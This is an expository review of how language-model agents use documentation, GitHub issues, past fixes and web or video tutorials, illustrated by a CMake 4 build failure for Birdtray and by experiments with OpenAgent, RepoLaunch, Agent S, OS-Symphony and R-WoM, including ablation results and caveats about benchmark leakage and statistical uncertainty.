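# Documentation, Issues and Past Fixes as Guidance for Language-Model Agents

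## What documentation, issues and past fixes can tell an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It issues a command or a click, receives the result and chooses the next action. The program around the model, called the harness, supplies tools and instructions and records the work so far. *Agentic AI for Software* (Roychoudhury, 2025) describes one such agent, OpenHands, which can open a shell, browse the web or consult the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, as a human developer would.

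People who install or change unfamiliar software usually read its documentation, meaning the manuals, README files and migration guides that explain it to users and developers. They also search its issues, which are public reports of bugs and requests with the discussion below each one, and look for a change that already solved the same problem. An agent can read all of this too, but it is harder to say how much the reading improves its work. One small installation job illustrates most of the factors that matter.

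### A build that fails

Suppose a user asks an agent to install Birdtray, a Linux program that shows the number of unread Thunderbird emails in the system tray. The agent downloads the source code of release 1.11.4 and runs CMake, the tool that checks a machine and prepares code for compiling. CMake stops at the first line of the project's configuration file.

Someone who ran into the same failure pasted the error into the comments on the Arch User Repository's *Package Details* page for Birdtray, along with its cause. The configuration file declares 3.1.0 as the oldest CMake version it supports, and the user's machine had CMake 4. According to the release notes, CMake 4.0 removed compatibility with versions older than 3.5, so declaring 3.1.0 now produces an error. The pasted message also includes a quick workaround, which is to add the flag `-DCMAKE_POLICY_VERSION_MINIMUM=3.5` and try again.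 CMake's developers created that setting to help packagers and users with projects that nobody has updated.

Birdtray's developers warn in the README that on Wayland, a display system for Linux desktops, mail monitoring works but showing and hiding the Thunderbird window does not. An agent that has read this will not mistake the missing feature for a broken build and start over. Some READMEs also give build commands. The one for multimon-ng, a radio decoder, has complete sets for two build tools, CMake and qmake. When multimon-ng failed to build with CMake 4 in a test recorded in Debian's *multimon-ng* (2025), a reader of that README could try qmake instead.

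The merged fix, usually a proposed change (a pull request) that the maintainers have reviewed and accepted, shows the lasting repair. In October 2025 the Debian developer Adrian Bunk took a change from the Birdtray project that raises the declared minimum and applied it to Debian's copy of the program, as the patch (the exact set of edits) on Ubuntu's site shows. That copy was release 1.9.0, so an agent building 1.11.4 has to find the corresponding line in that release and make the same kind of change there.

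Either setting the flag or editing the file should get Birdtray past the error, and the error message doesn't indicate which is better. *CMake 4.0*, the Fedora Linux distribution's plan for the upgrade, estimates that the flag would unblock 90% of the failing builds. It still generally advises against the flag, because it does nothing for the original project and can hide a failure when a package passes its old declaration on to other software. The working rule in Le's (2025) *disciplining-minipod*, a bug report to the maintainer of one affected package, is to edit the file if someone still maintains the project and use the flag otherwise. Birdtray's latest code already has the higher minimum, which suggests editing the file.

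An agent can use documentation, issues and past fixes to write out its subtasks, which are parts of the job that each have their own goal and check. Dividing a task this way is called decomposition.

1. Install what Birdtray needs: CMake, the Qt 5 and X11 libraries and Thunderbird 60 or later, all of which Debian lists for its own package. Check that they are present.
2. Compare the machine's CMake version with the minimum in the configuration file. If the version is 4.0 or later and the minimum is below 3.5, the known cause applies. Otherwise, look for another.
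3. Raise the declared minimum to 3.5. Keep the flag in reserve.
4. Configure again in an empty build directory, and go on only if CMake finishes without an error.
5. Compile and install.
6. Start Birdtray beside Thunderbird and see whether the unread count appears. On Wayland, ignore the show and hide function.

A capable agent might well finish this job using only the error message, since it includes the flag. Reading the documentation, issues and past fixes helps the agent choose a better repair and do a better final check. The gain could be much larger for the many errors that come with no suggested remedy.

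### Plans, and how the text reaches the model

The agent could write that list after some background reading, before running its first command. Or it could start with the obvious steps (install the libraries, configure, compile) and add steps 2 and 3 when configuring fails. Planning ahead avoids failed attempts if the agent correctly guesses what will go wrong. Revising the list after a failure lets the agent use evidence, but it has to learn something from the failure.

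*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Repo2Run, an agent that sets up code repositories, responded to an error while installing a Python extension for home automation. When the installer reported conflicting requirements, Repo2Run repeated nearly the same commands, then switched to a different installer, which brought in other versions and further errors. The paper also notes that a repair can look successful and cause a conflict only several steps later. Its own system therefore takes a snapshot of the environment before trying a stored fix, and can undo several bad attempts at once.

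*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 133 studies of systems that fix reported issues. It contrasts pipelines, where the designer sets the stages in advance (find the faulty code, repair it, test it), with agents that choose their steps as they go. Pipelines cost less and are easier to control, while agents need less hand-written procedure but have more trouble recovering from errors. Many current systems combine the two.

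How the text reaches the model is a separate choice. With retrieval, text relevant to the task is found and added to the model's input. The harness can do this before the model starts, or the model can decide mid-task to look something up; Chen and colleagues call these passive and active retrieval. The alternative is to include the same text in every task, whether or not it applies. A standing note that the machine has CMake 4, and that old projects need a higher minimum CMake version, would have prevented the agent's first failure with Birdtray. On a spreadsheet task, the same note would only take up room in the model's limited input. Active retrieval avoids that waste, but the agent has to notice that it is missing something and then search with the right words.

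### Where a model's own knowledge stops

Models are trained on a lot of software text, which is often sufficient for common tools but not for rare ones. Chen and colleagues cite tests on ArkTS, a little-used extension of the programming language TypeScript, in which general-purpose models used TypeScript patterns that ArkTS, the stricter language, doesn't allow.

New versions cause trouble even with tools that appear thousands of times in every model's training data. Fedora's packagers counted 776 affected packages among the 2,359 that depend on CMake, about a third, though they note that not every failure comes from the upgrade. A model trained before CMake 4 would have learned from examples in which the old declarations worked everywhere. The training data of a model trained in 2026 probably covers this change but won't cover the next one. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in agent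 software, finds the same pattern among the libraries that developers use to build agents, where new releases often bring conflicting requirements. It recommends reviewing a library's open issues before adopting it.

Documentation, issues and past fixes can also tell an agent about a project's conventions. Fedora's packagers want a range such as `3.12...4.0` instead of a single minimum, so that the next upgrade of this kind does less damage. Another project's maintainers may want something else, and an agent can't know from general training alone what they will accept.

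Sometimes the text that would help an agent does not exist yet. In *dev-cpp/pystring-1.1.4-r1*, Förster (2025) reported on 25 March that a small C++ library failed to build with CMake 4 on Gentoo, another Linux distribution. The thread contained little more than the error log until 26 May, when a patch closed the report. On Debian's mailing list (2025), developers confirmed in late September that 794 of 974 such bugs were still open. An agent working on one of those packages would have found a report but no fix in Debian. A fix for another package could still have helped, since one developer on the list described people making the same change by hand in hundreds of packages.

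### What current systems read

Chen and colleagues sorted the knowledge used in their 133 studies into eight kinds. A study can use several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The right-hand column applies each kind to Birdtray.

| Kind of knowledge | Share of studies | In the Birdtray job |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | 96.2% | The line that declares the minimum version |
| Development tools | 77.4% | How to run CMake and read its output |
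| Experience from earlier attempts | 51.1% | A note from another failed build |
| Repository history | 31.6% | The merged fix |
| Design and architecture | 9.8% | Which component controls the window |
| Technology stack | 3.0% | The rule that CMake 4 rejects minimums below 3.5 |
| Programming language | 2.3% | The rules of C++ |
| Application domain | 0.8% | How mail programs count unread messages |

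Four of the 133 studies used the kind of fact that explains the Birdtray failure. Eleven (8.3%) used documents of any sort (READMEs, manuals, tutorials, specifications). Agents have mostly looked up code even when researchers let them decide what to retrieve. Of the uses of active retrieval that the survey recorded, 86% concerned the repository's existing code.

These counts show what researchers built and don't measure what works. They also reflect the survey's starting point, which was papers citing SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a system must fix real issues in a repository that comes with tests. Such a task provides code and test output. Chen and colleagues say documents are also neglected because, in open-source projects, they are often incomplete, out of date or unconnected to the issue at hand. That may be a good reason to leave them out, but it may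 also be that hardly anyone has checked whether they help.

### The benefit as a sum

A simple account of what the material is worth to an agent looks like this:

**benefit = (chance of finding the right text) × (gain when the agent finds it) − (harm done by wrong text)**

The harm is the chance that the agent follows wrong text, multiplied by what it loses by doing so. Wrong text is usually the correct answer to a different problem that looks the same. After fixing a number of the CMake 4 failures, Bunk wrote that no other cause had turned up so far. Watson (2025) replied on the Debian list that he had met another cause, and linked to it. An agent that has read fifty threads recommending a higher minimum CMake version would probably try that on the affected package too. Zhou and colleagues give a Python example in which `ModuleNotFoundError` can mean either a missing Python package or a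 missing system library, which need different repairs.

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 40% of its installation jobs without any material. It finds the right text in 60% of jobs, which raises its success rate on those jobs to 70%, a gain of 30 points. In another 25% it follows wrong text, which lowers the rate to 28%, a loss of 12 points. In the remaining 15% it finds nothing, and the rate stays at 40%.

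benefit = 0.60 × 30 − 0.25 × 12 = 18 − 3 = 15 points

The agent now completes 55% of its jobs. With perfect search it would have completed 70%, so it misses half of the possible gain. Of those 15 points, it loses 12 because it never found the texts it needed and 3 because it used texts it should have ignored.

The invented case assumes that all jobs are equally hard, which real jobs are not. Popular software has the most documentation and answered questions, but it is also the software the model can already handle best without them. If the agent finds the right text mainly where it needs it least, the gain in those jobs will be smaller than the average gain, and the formula will overstate the benefit unless it uses the smaller figure. The formula also leaves out time and money, which matter when an agent reads ten pages to avoid running one command.

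### How researchers measure it

The basic test is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the material, changing nothing else. Coding tasks are usually scored by the resolved rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's change passes all the required tests. Zhou and colleagues ran their system with and without its store of past repairs, using the same language model, a fresh environment and a limit of one hour for each run. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. Removing the whole store measures the combined effect of finding, gain and harm, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

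To isolate the gain from correct text, experimenters can give the agent an oracle document, the correct text for the task. The chance of finding the text is then 1 and the harm from wrong text is close to zero. If an agent does well with the oracle document but poorly with its own search, better search should help. If it does no better even with the oracle document, it either already knew the content or could not act on it, and better search would not help.

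An agent's results also vary from run to run. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) takes a typical precaution and averages three independent runs per setting, with at most 250 steps and $3 per task. Equal limits are important because reading uses up steps. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of chance in the agent's behaviour, but not in the choice of tasks. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the score is about 5 percentage points, so a 4-point improvement on a test of that size is weak evidence.

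A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. The invented agent that went from 40% to 55% gained 15 points, or 37.5% in relative terms, and reporting only "37.5% better" makes the same result sound far larger. Leaving out the unit also causes confusion. Zhou and colleagues report in their introduction that their system passed on 92% of 100 repositories and beat the best general-purpose agent "by 19%". That agent scored 73% if they mean points, or about 77% if they mean a relative gain.

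The hardest thing to control is leakage, where the answer to a test task reaches the agent through its training data, search results or stored material. The risk is built into SWE-bench because, as Chen and colleagues explain, its makers took the tasks from merged pull requests in popular open-source projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but the fix itself is public. Finding the merged fix is a good result for someone who just wants Birdtray installed, but it amounts to copying the answer in an experiment on whether agents can learn from *other* fixes.

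Comparing runs with and without the material does not remove the problem, because the routes distort the result in different directions. If the model reproduces the fix from its training data, the agent succeeds without help, which makes the material look less useful than it is. The material looks more useful than it is when the fix turns up in a search or is in the store of past repairs, because only the assisted agent benefits. To prevent recall from training, experimenters can choose tasks newer than the model's training data. For the other routes, they have to block the pages that contain the fix, delete later changes from the agent's copy of the repository, and keep the test tasks' own fixes out of the store.

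## OpenAgent: setting up unfamiliar repositories with help from GitHub issues

Unlike the Birdtray job, where the user had already chosen the program, OpenAgent takes requests from people who may not know which software they need. It searches GitHub, a site that hosts public code, for a repository that can do the job, then installs it, runs it and returns the result. Lyu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *GITAGENT*, presented the first version that December under the name GitAgent. *GITAGENT* was an early paper to propose that an agent stuck on unfamiliar software should search the project's issues and pull requests. Lyu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub*, renamed the system and tested it on a much larger scale.

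In a typical request, a finance researcher asks for a forecasting model trained on Chinese share prices and a simulation of how its trades would have performed. OpenAgent turned one such request into GitHub topic labels, including "fintech" and "market-forecasting", and searched for them. It rejected a candidate that seemed not to support the right type of model and chose Qlib, Microsoft's platform for investment research.

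### Agents that call other agents

OpenAgent is a hierarchy of agents, all running on the same language model with different instructions. An agent can act directly, for instance by running a command or reading a file, or it can call a lower agent and give it a narrower request. Each agent chooses its next action from its own request and its own history:

**next action = agent(request, action 1, result 1, …, last action, last result)**

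When a lower agent finishes, its report becomes one more result in the caller's history. That history doesn't include every command used to edit a file, which leaves more of the model's limited input for the main job.

The original design has four phases.

| Phase | Work | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Check the repositories already in storage, then search GitHub by name or topic and judge the candidates | READMEs |
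| Setup | Install the repository and download its data | README, and pull requests if something is broken |
| Apply | Run the software on the request, editing its settings if necessary | README, and issues if instructions are missing |
| Store | Save the working installation with notes for next time | README |

The designers fixed these phases, the kinds of subtask inside them and the instructions for each agent. The model chooses the next phase, subtask or action. It can go back and choose another repository if the first proves unsuitable, and when it meets an error, it decides whether to search and how to word the query. It breaks the task down as it works instead of writing a full plan first.

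The instructions still steer the model quite firmly, and much of what looks like its own resourcefulness was the designers' suggestion. In the 2023 version, the instructions tell the setup agent to look for a ready-made installation script, to give up if it hasn't found one after one or two tries, and to consider reading the pull requests if the script fails.

Newer systems also leave the plan implicit. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) criticises several recent setup agents for keeping track of a repository's requirements, and which ones the agent has already met, only in the running record of commands. The Birdtray plan listed these as separate steps with checks, but an OpenAgent user would have to reconstruct them from the log.

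### From an error to someone else's fix

Lyu and colleagues call the first level of learning "in-task", meaning that the agent learns from other people while doing the job. When a higher-level agent encounters a problem, it can call an Issue/PR (pull request) agent, which condenses the problem into a short statement and searches GitHub for it. The Issue/PR agent then reads the results one by one and judges whether each would solve the problem. If one would, it reports the solution to the higher-level agent, which tries it.

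For example, OpenAgent's setup agent tried to install Bringing-Old-Photos-Back-to-Life, a Microsoft program for restoring photographs. The program comes with a Dockerfile, a script that builds a container (an isolated software environment) from a ready-made base image. The agent found the script and ran it, but the build failed because the base image, `nvidia/cuda:11.1-base-ubuntu20.04`, was missing from the online registry.

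The setup agent requested a search of the pull requests, using the error message almost word for word. The search found a pull request whose author explained that the original base image was no longer available and had replaced it with a current one. OpenAgent saved the patch to a file, and a file-editing agent made the corresponding changes to the Dockerfile, which included upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, from version 11.1 to 12.1.0. The second build succeeded.

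This problem was easy to search for because the name of the missing image is a distinctive string that anyone with the same problem would probably quote. The fix carried some risk because OpenAgent was relying on a stranger's proposal. The maintainers had evidently not merged the pull request, since the copy that OpenAgent downloaded still had the fault. A successful build also does not prove that the program restores photographs correctly with the newer CUDA. In the 2023 trial, which ran 12 requests for this program five times each, OpenAgent completed setup in 85.0% of runs and the whole job in 63.3%.

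In some of the failed runs, the agent edited the broken Dockerfile without looking for the pull request that had the relevant information. It had a tool for finding the pull request but didn't detect that it needed help.

Issues can also help when nothing has crashed. One user wanted Qlib to produce a file listing every simulated trade. The agent followed the README to set the dates, and the program ran but output only summary figures. The agent then found an issue in which someone had asked for much the same thing and got an answer. It added the suggested lines to the settings file, and Qlib then logged each trade.

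### How well it worked

The 2023 trial covered 30 requests and four repositories. GitAgent, running on GPT-4, completed 69.4%, but the trial tested no other system for comparison. For the 2025 paper, Lyu and colleagues built a benchmark called OpenAct. They asked specialists for suitable problems, chose 21 repositories and had GPT-4 draft requests. They then checked by hand that the repository could fulfil each request, and kept 113. Each request comes in three versions, for a total of 339. One version names the repository, one hints at its field and one gives no hint.

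GPT-4 also graded each final answer by comparing it with an expert's. The table gives pass rates for GPT-4 without tools and for OpenAgent running on GPT-4.

| Domain | Repositories | Requests | GPT-4 alone | OpenAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | 45 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| Chemistry | 4 | 66 | 68.2% | 34.9% |
| Bioinformatics | 2 | 30 | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Computer vision | 6 | 90 | 0.0% | 45.6% |
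| Network analysis | 2 | 30 | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Security analysis | 2 | 30 | 0.0% | 43.3% |
| Visualization | 3 | 48 | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The other main baseline was ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting. It had the same actions as OpenAgent. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the older and weaker of the two models, the plain model averaged 11.5%, ReAct 2.4% and OpenAgent 17.1%. With GPT-4 the averages were 19.5%, 24.6% and 47.3%. (The 47.3% gives every domain equal weight. Counting every request equally, as the plain model's average does, brings it down to about 46%.)

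ReAct scored 2.4%, lower than the 11.5% for a model with no tools. The model without tools passed requests only in chemistry and visualization, where it could sometimes answer from what it already knew. Lyu and colleagues think that forcing a model to use tools on such questions gives it more chances to make mistakes, and the GPT-4 results fit that explanation. In those two domains, GPT-4 alone passed 58% of requests and OpenAgent passed 35%. In the other five, GPT-4 alone passed none and OpenAgent passed about 52%. Using OpenAgent only for those five domains and letting GPT-4 answer the rest directly would have raised the overall pass rate to about 54%.

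All these scores are now history. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

### What the issues and pull requests added

Lyu and colleagues repeated the main experiment without the actions for reading issues and pull requests. The pass rate fell from 47.3% to 40.3%, so community fixes added 7 percentage points. Even without them, OpenAgent was almost 16 points ahead of ReAct, so most of its lead over that baseline seems to come from dividing the work among agents.

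The 7-point difference is uncertain. With two independent samples of 339 requests each, it would have a standard error of just under 4 points. Both runs used the same requests, which should make the comparison more precise. But the 339 requests are 113 requests in three versions each, from only 21 repositories, so a single fix that gets one repository working could change many results at once.

The figure may also understate the benefit for someone who already knows which repository to install. OpenAgent found the right repository in 96% of requests that named it, 66% of those that gave a hint and 32% of those that gave none, or about 65% overall. When it chose the wrong repository, issues from the right one couldn't help with the setup. If all of the benefit came from requests where it found the right repository, the gain on those requests was nearer 11 points.

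The ablation removed issues and pull requests together, so it can't show which mattered more. Both runs kept the README, so the 7-point difference doesn't include the value of ordinary build instructions, which later experiments with a system called CompileAgent measured.

As further evidence, Lyu and colleagues report that repositories with wrong setup instructions had almost the same pass rate (57.4%) as those whose instructions had only gaps or slight flaws (57.7%). They credit this to learning from issues and pull requests. That may be right, but showing it requires the same two figures for the version without issues, to see whether the gap is wider there.

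### Notes from earlier jobs

The second level of learning is "cross-task". After a job, OpenAgent saves the working installation as a Docker image, along with a description of what the repository can do and notes on how to use it efficiently. When a similar request arrives, the agent can load the image and skip the setup phase.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues ran 51 requests for Qlib and the chemistry program AiZynthFinder, let OpenAgent store its work, and then ran the same requests again. GPT-4's pass rate rose from 47.0% to 82.3%. With GPT-4's notes, GPT-3.5's pass rate rose from 17.6% to 58.8%, higher than GPT-4's rate without notes.

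The weaker model's gain is striking, but the design has a leakage problem, because the notes came from working on the very requests in the test. The second run also started with the right repository already installed, so the notes account for only part of the improvement. The experiment supports keeping a working installation for repeat jobs. It would take new requests, or better still new repositories, to show that the notes teach anything general. (Lyu and colleagues left this kind of learning out of the main experiment, so it does not affect the 47.3%.)

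OpenAgent also files its notes under the repository they came from, which limits their use elsewhere. SetupX, the system by Zhou and colleagues that tries stored fixes and can undo them, looks up experience by error instead. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), its retriever agent picks the stored entries that best match the current errors and passes them to the agent doing the installation. A lesson from one repository can then help with another. MemGovern applies a similar idea to bug repair, with 135,000 summaries of past fixes.

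### RepoLaunch and searching the web for errors

Later setup agents also search after an error, but across more sources. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced RepoLaunch, which builds environments for testing coding agents. When it has a problem, it can search the web or the project's issue tracker.

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that works across nine programming languages on Linux and Windows. A preparation agent collects the repository's instruction and configuration files and picks a base image. A setup agent then installs and compiles the software, using a web-search tool to help resolve errors. Once most of the project's tests pass, a separate agent checks the build and sends it back if it finds problems. This is stricter than only requiring the container to build. When people reviewed 100 of the approved builds, they found two incomplete.

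Using GPT-5, Li and colleagues tested RepoLaunch with and without the search tool.

| | With web search | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 152 builds | 78.9% | 71.7% | 7.2 points |
| Windows, 200 builds | 60.5% | 51.5% | 9.0 points |

The agent also needed fewer steps when it could search, averaging 25.0 instead of 27.7 on Linux and 41.2 instead of 48.6 on Windows. The gains are close to OpenAgent's 7 points, but the experiments differ too much for the similarity to mean much. A web search can return manuals, forum answers and issues, so this ablation is even weaker evidence about issues in particular. Each difference has a standard error of around 5 points, assuming the builds are independent, though it helps that both are in the same direction.

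Written instructions mattered about as much on Windows. RepoLaunch gives its agents a short guide to the common build and test tools for each language, and removing it lowered the build success rate from 60.5% to 52.5%.

Li and colleagues found that about a third of the repositories that seemed to need just one command still ran into build or test errors, and they couldn't reliably predict which ones would. This favours searching after an error occurs, as OpenAgent does, over trying to save money by searching only for projects that look difficult. Many failures also have causes that a web search can't fix. Among the C and C++ projects that RepoLaunch failed to build, 61.2% ran out of time or memory.

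Better models have reduced the need for this kind of help. With Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch built 90.8% of the 152 Linux cases. SWE-agent, a general coding agent given only a command line and a file editor, built 81.6% with the same model, more than RepoLaunch built with GPT-5 and web search. Li and colleagues measured the effect of web search only with GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of the 7 to 9 point gain would remain with a stronger model.

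## Agent S: planning desktop tasks from web searches and stored experience

OpenAgent works mostly through a command line and searches for help after something has gone wrong. Agent S, which the company Simular released in October 2024, operates ordinary desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard and searches the web before acting. *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons for planning this way. Applications change too often for a model to know them all from training, and long tasks have interdependent steps that must be done in the right order.

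Agent S was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu Linux desktop. The tasks use real programs, including the LibreOffice office suite, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program and the GIMP image editor.

### One human source and two of its own

Agent S has a manager that plans and workers that carry out the plan, all running on the same language model. They draw on three kinds of text, only one of which comes from people.

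| Source | Written by | Contents | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web knowledge | People, with a search engine condensing the results | How-to instructions | The manager, before planning |
| Narrative memory | Agent S | Summaries of whole tasks, both successes and failures, without the individual clicks | The manager, before planning |
| Episodic memory | Agent S | Subtasks that a worker marked as done, with the exact actions | A worker, for its subtask |

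Agent S builds its two memories by practising before the test, and it keeps adding summaries during the test. A language model invented the practice tasks. Some were the 50 most common tasks for the benchmark's applications, and others started from the same screens as the test tasks but had different goals. A language-model evaluator summarised each practice attempt, which Agent S made with only web knowledge to help. Its notes therefore contain some human knowledge from the web, which makes the two kinds of source hard to separate completely.

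### A sales spreadsheet, from request to chart

In the paper's example, a user asks for total sales, average monthly sales and visualizations. The manager turns the request and the current screen into a search query of the form "How to do X". The user doesn't name a program, so the manager has to infer from the screen that it should search for LibreOffice Calc instructions.

The manager uses this query twice. A web search finds instructions for making a chart: select the cells that contain the data, then click the Insert Chart icon on the Standard toolbar. A search of narrative memory, which looks for the stored task closest in meaning, finds a note that similar calculations in Calc used the SUM formula. The manager merges the two results into one guideline and writes an ordered list of subtasks:

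1. Calculate the total sales.
2. Calculate the average sales.
3. Create a chart.

It also attaches some background information to each subtask. In outline, the planning looks like this:

**query = model(task, screen)**

**guideline = model(web results, similar past task)**

**subtasks with notes = model(guideline)**

A worker then takes the first subtask and searches episodic memory for a similar one, using the user's request, the subtask and the manager's notes. The match describes how to sum a column, including the typing and dragging involved. Before each action, the worker checks whether the last one succeeded, describes the screen and states in words what to do next. It then issues a single command, such as one to type `=SUM(Sheet1.A2:A20)` into a cell. Another component watches for repeated actions and suggests alternatives.

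When the worker judges that the total is in place, it reports success and the next worker starts on the average. If the worker making the chart gets stuck, it can report failure. The manager then writes a new list of subtasks that starts from the current spreadsheet, with the total and average already filled in.

Replanning depends on the worker detecting its own failure. If the sales figures continued to row 30, the formula above would give the wrong total, and a worker that missed this would report success. The manager would not replan, and the faulty procedure would enter episodic memory as a good example.

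### Results on OSWorld

Agent S completed 20.58% of the 369 tasks using GPT-4o. OSWorld's standard agent completed 11.21% with the same model and the same kind of information about the screen. Agent S completed about 35 more tasks, a relative gain of 83.6%.

The gain varied by type of task. In professional software (GIMP and the code editor VS Code), the success rate rose from 14.29% to 36.73%. It rose less, from 7.46% to 10.53%, on tasks that involve several applications, although planning might be expected to matter most there. Agent S also did better than a comparable agent on 154 Windows tasks, completing 18.2% of them against 13.3%.

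These totals reflect everything new in Agent S, including practice from the test's own starting screens and a simpler set of commands for controlling the desktop. To separate the effects of these changes, Agashe and colleagues ran ablations on 65 OSWorld tasks chosen to cover all the categories. The task counts below are rounded.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks completed (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
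| Full Agent S | 26.15% | 17 |
| Without web knowledge | 16.80% | 11 |
| Without narrative memory | 21.41% | 14 |
| Without episodic memory | 18.46% | 12 |
| Without any of the three | 13.85% | 9 |
| Without hierarchical planning | 20.00% | 13 |
| Without the practice tasks | 15.38% | 10 |

Agent S completed about six fewer tasks without web knowledge, a larger drop than from removing either memory. This is the paper's most direct evidence that human-written instructions help, but the sample is small. For two independent samples of 65 tasks, a difference of 9.35 points would have a standard error of about 7 points. The sales spreadsheet shows clearly how the system works, but web search had no measurable benefit for office tasks, where Agent S completed two of 17 with or without it.

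Hierarchical planning means dividing the work between a manager and workers. Without it, a single agent with access to the same kinds of knowledge completed 13 tasks instead of 17. When neither version had any retrieved knowledge, the single agent completed eight and the manager with its workers completed nine. Dividing the task seems to have helped mainly when the manager had something to base the division on, though a difference of a few tasks can't establish that. (An experiment with recorded steps in Google Slides tests the effect of grouping steps more directly.)

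Better plans alone could not have fixed most of the remaining failures. Agashe and colleagues found planning errors in 35% of the failed tasks. In 53%, the agent had trouble selecting the right element on the screen, and in 80% it made poor decisions while carrying out the plan, such as repeating an action. Many tasks had more than one kind of error.

### Searching during the task

Agent S has to predict at the start what information it will need. *OS-SYMPHONY* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the main agent request a tutorial at any step. A second agent reviews the main agent's progress and can report that the main agent lacks a tutorial, for example when its last three steps repeat an earlier sequence.

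The main agent then writes a how-to question and passes it to a searcher along with a screenshot. The searcher opens Chrome in a separate environment, so it can't disturb the task. It clicks and scrolls through web pages and sees their pictures as well as their text. Its instructions encourage it to compare several pages before writing a step-by-step tutorial, which stays in the main agent's input for the rest of the task. If it finds nothing relevant, it has to report failure, because a long or wrong tutorial could mislead the main agent.

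One OSWorld task required a built-in feature of Thunderbird. Agent S3, a later version of Agent S, clicked the wrong button, which looked like a settings button, and then repeated itself until it ran out of steps. OS-Symphony requested a tutorial at its first step. Its searcher found an explanation on the question-and-answer site Super User, and its main agent clicked the correct button at step four.

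With GPT-5 and a limit of 100 steps, OS-Symphony completed 65.84% of OSWorld, compared with 62.63% for Agent S3. (These and the other recent scores for the original benchmark generally come from OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 revision, and often leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive.)

### Demonstrations from videos

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, built a system that lets an agent use video tutorials, which show where to click, during a task. When asked to fill each blank cell with the value above it, for example, the system searches YouTube for a matching LibreOffice Calc tutorial. A model chooses up to ten videos by their titles and descriptions, then checks the transcript and ten frames of each to confirm that it shows the program in use.

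The system compares video frames, and a model infers each click or keystroke from the changes on the screen, because a video doesn't list the presenter's actions. The system also cuts the video into short demonstrations and gives each one a goal, such as finding all occurrences of something in a spreadsheet. Before each action, the agent can keep its current demonstration, choose a different one or use none, so it never has to follow a whole video whose task only partly matches its own.

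### Predicting what an action will do

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) used tutorials to help an agent choose between possible actions. R-WoM stands for "retrieval-augmented world model". The world model here is a language model that predicts how the computer will respond to an action.

The system first retrieves passages from a store of official documentation and WikiHow articles. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the world model uses the passages to predict the next few screens after each one. The world model then ranks the predicted outcomes against each other, and the agent performs the action with the highest-ranked outcome.

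In one task, the agent had to insert a screenshot at the user's cursor. It lost the cursor position and got stuck when it had no tutorial, but with one it used the Insert Image command and kept the position.

Mei and colleagues first tested what models could predict unaided. Given two possible next screens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the right one 86% of the time. When it wrote complete plans for 40 tasks, 65% agreed with the documentation. The model usually predicted the result of one click correctly but was less reliable at planning a whole procedure, which a tutorial supplies.

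### How much the tutorials added

Differences in models and designs also affect these systems' total scores. The comparisons below change only, or almost only, the tutorials.

| System and use of tutorials | Model | Tasks | Without | With | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S: web knowledge for planning | GPT-4o | 65 | 16.80% | 26.15% | +9.35 |
| OS-Symphony: text-only search | GPT-5-Mini | 361 | 53.78% | 54.81% | +1.03 |
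| OS-Symphony: search that sees pages | GPT-5-Mini | 361 | 53.78% | 58.05% | +4.27 |
| Liu and colleagues: text at every step | GPT-5-Mini | 361 | 41.0% | 39.0% | −2.0 |
| Liu and colleagues: video demonstrations | GPT-5-Mini | 361 | 41.0% | 43.1% | +2.1 |
| Mei and colleagues: text, no prediction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 28.47% | 27.76% | −0.71 |
| R-WoM: text used for prediction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 31.24% | 39.13% | +7.89 |

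Text tutorials helped Agent S a lot, but in the later experiments simply giving the model similar text did little or lowered the score. Newer models may already know most of what a typical web tutorial contains. How an agent uses the text also matters. Liu and colleagues found their text tutorials with the same search method as Agent S, but gave them to the model at every step, whereas Agent S used them to write a plan. Their result is evidence against keeping a long tutorial in the model's input throughout a task, but it doesn't show that the Agent S planner would fail with a newer model.

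Liu and colleagues found at least one suitable video for 211 tasks. On those tasks, letting the agent choose short demonstrations from the videos raised its success rate from 46.8% to 50.3%. When they gave it a whole video instead, the rate was 45.8%, and when they removed the screenshots, it was 45.6%. Both rates are slightly lower than with no video, so the benefit depended on giving the agent short, relevant demonstrations with screenshots.

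OS-Symphony's search helped most with everyday applications such as Chrome and Thunderbird, raising success from 50.65% to 61.86%. It made almost no difference on tasks involving several applications, where the text-only search lowered the score from 48.06% to 39.30%.

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For two independent samples of 361 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be between 3 and 4 points. OS-Symphony's results also vary a lot between attempts. With GPT-5, it completed 74.14% of tasks in at least one of two attempts, over 8 points more than its single-attempt score.

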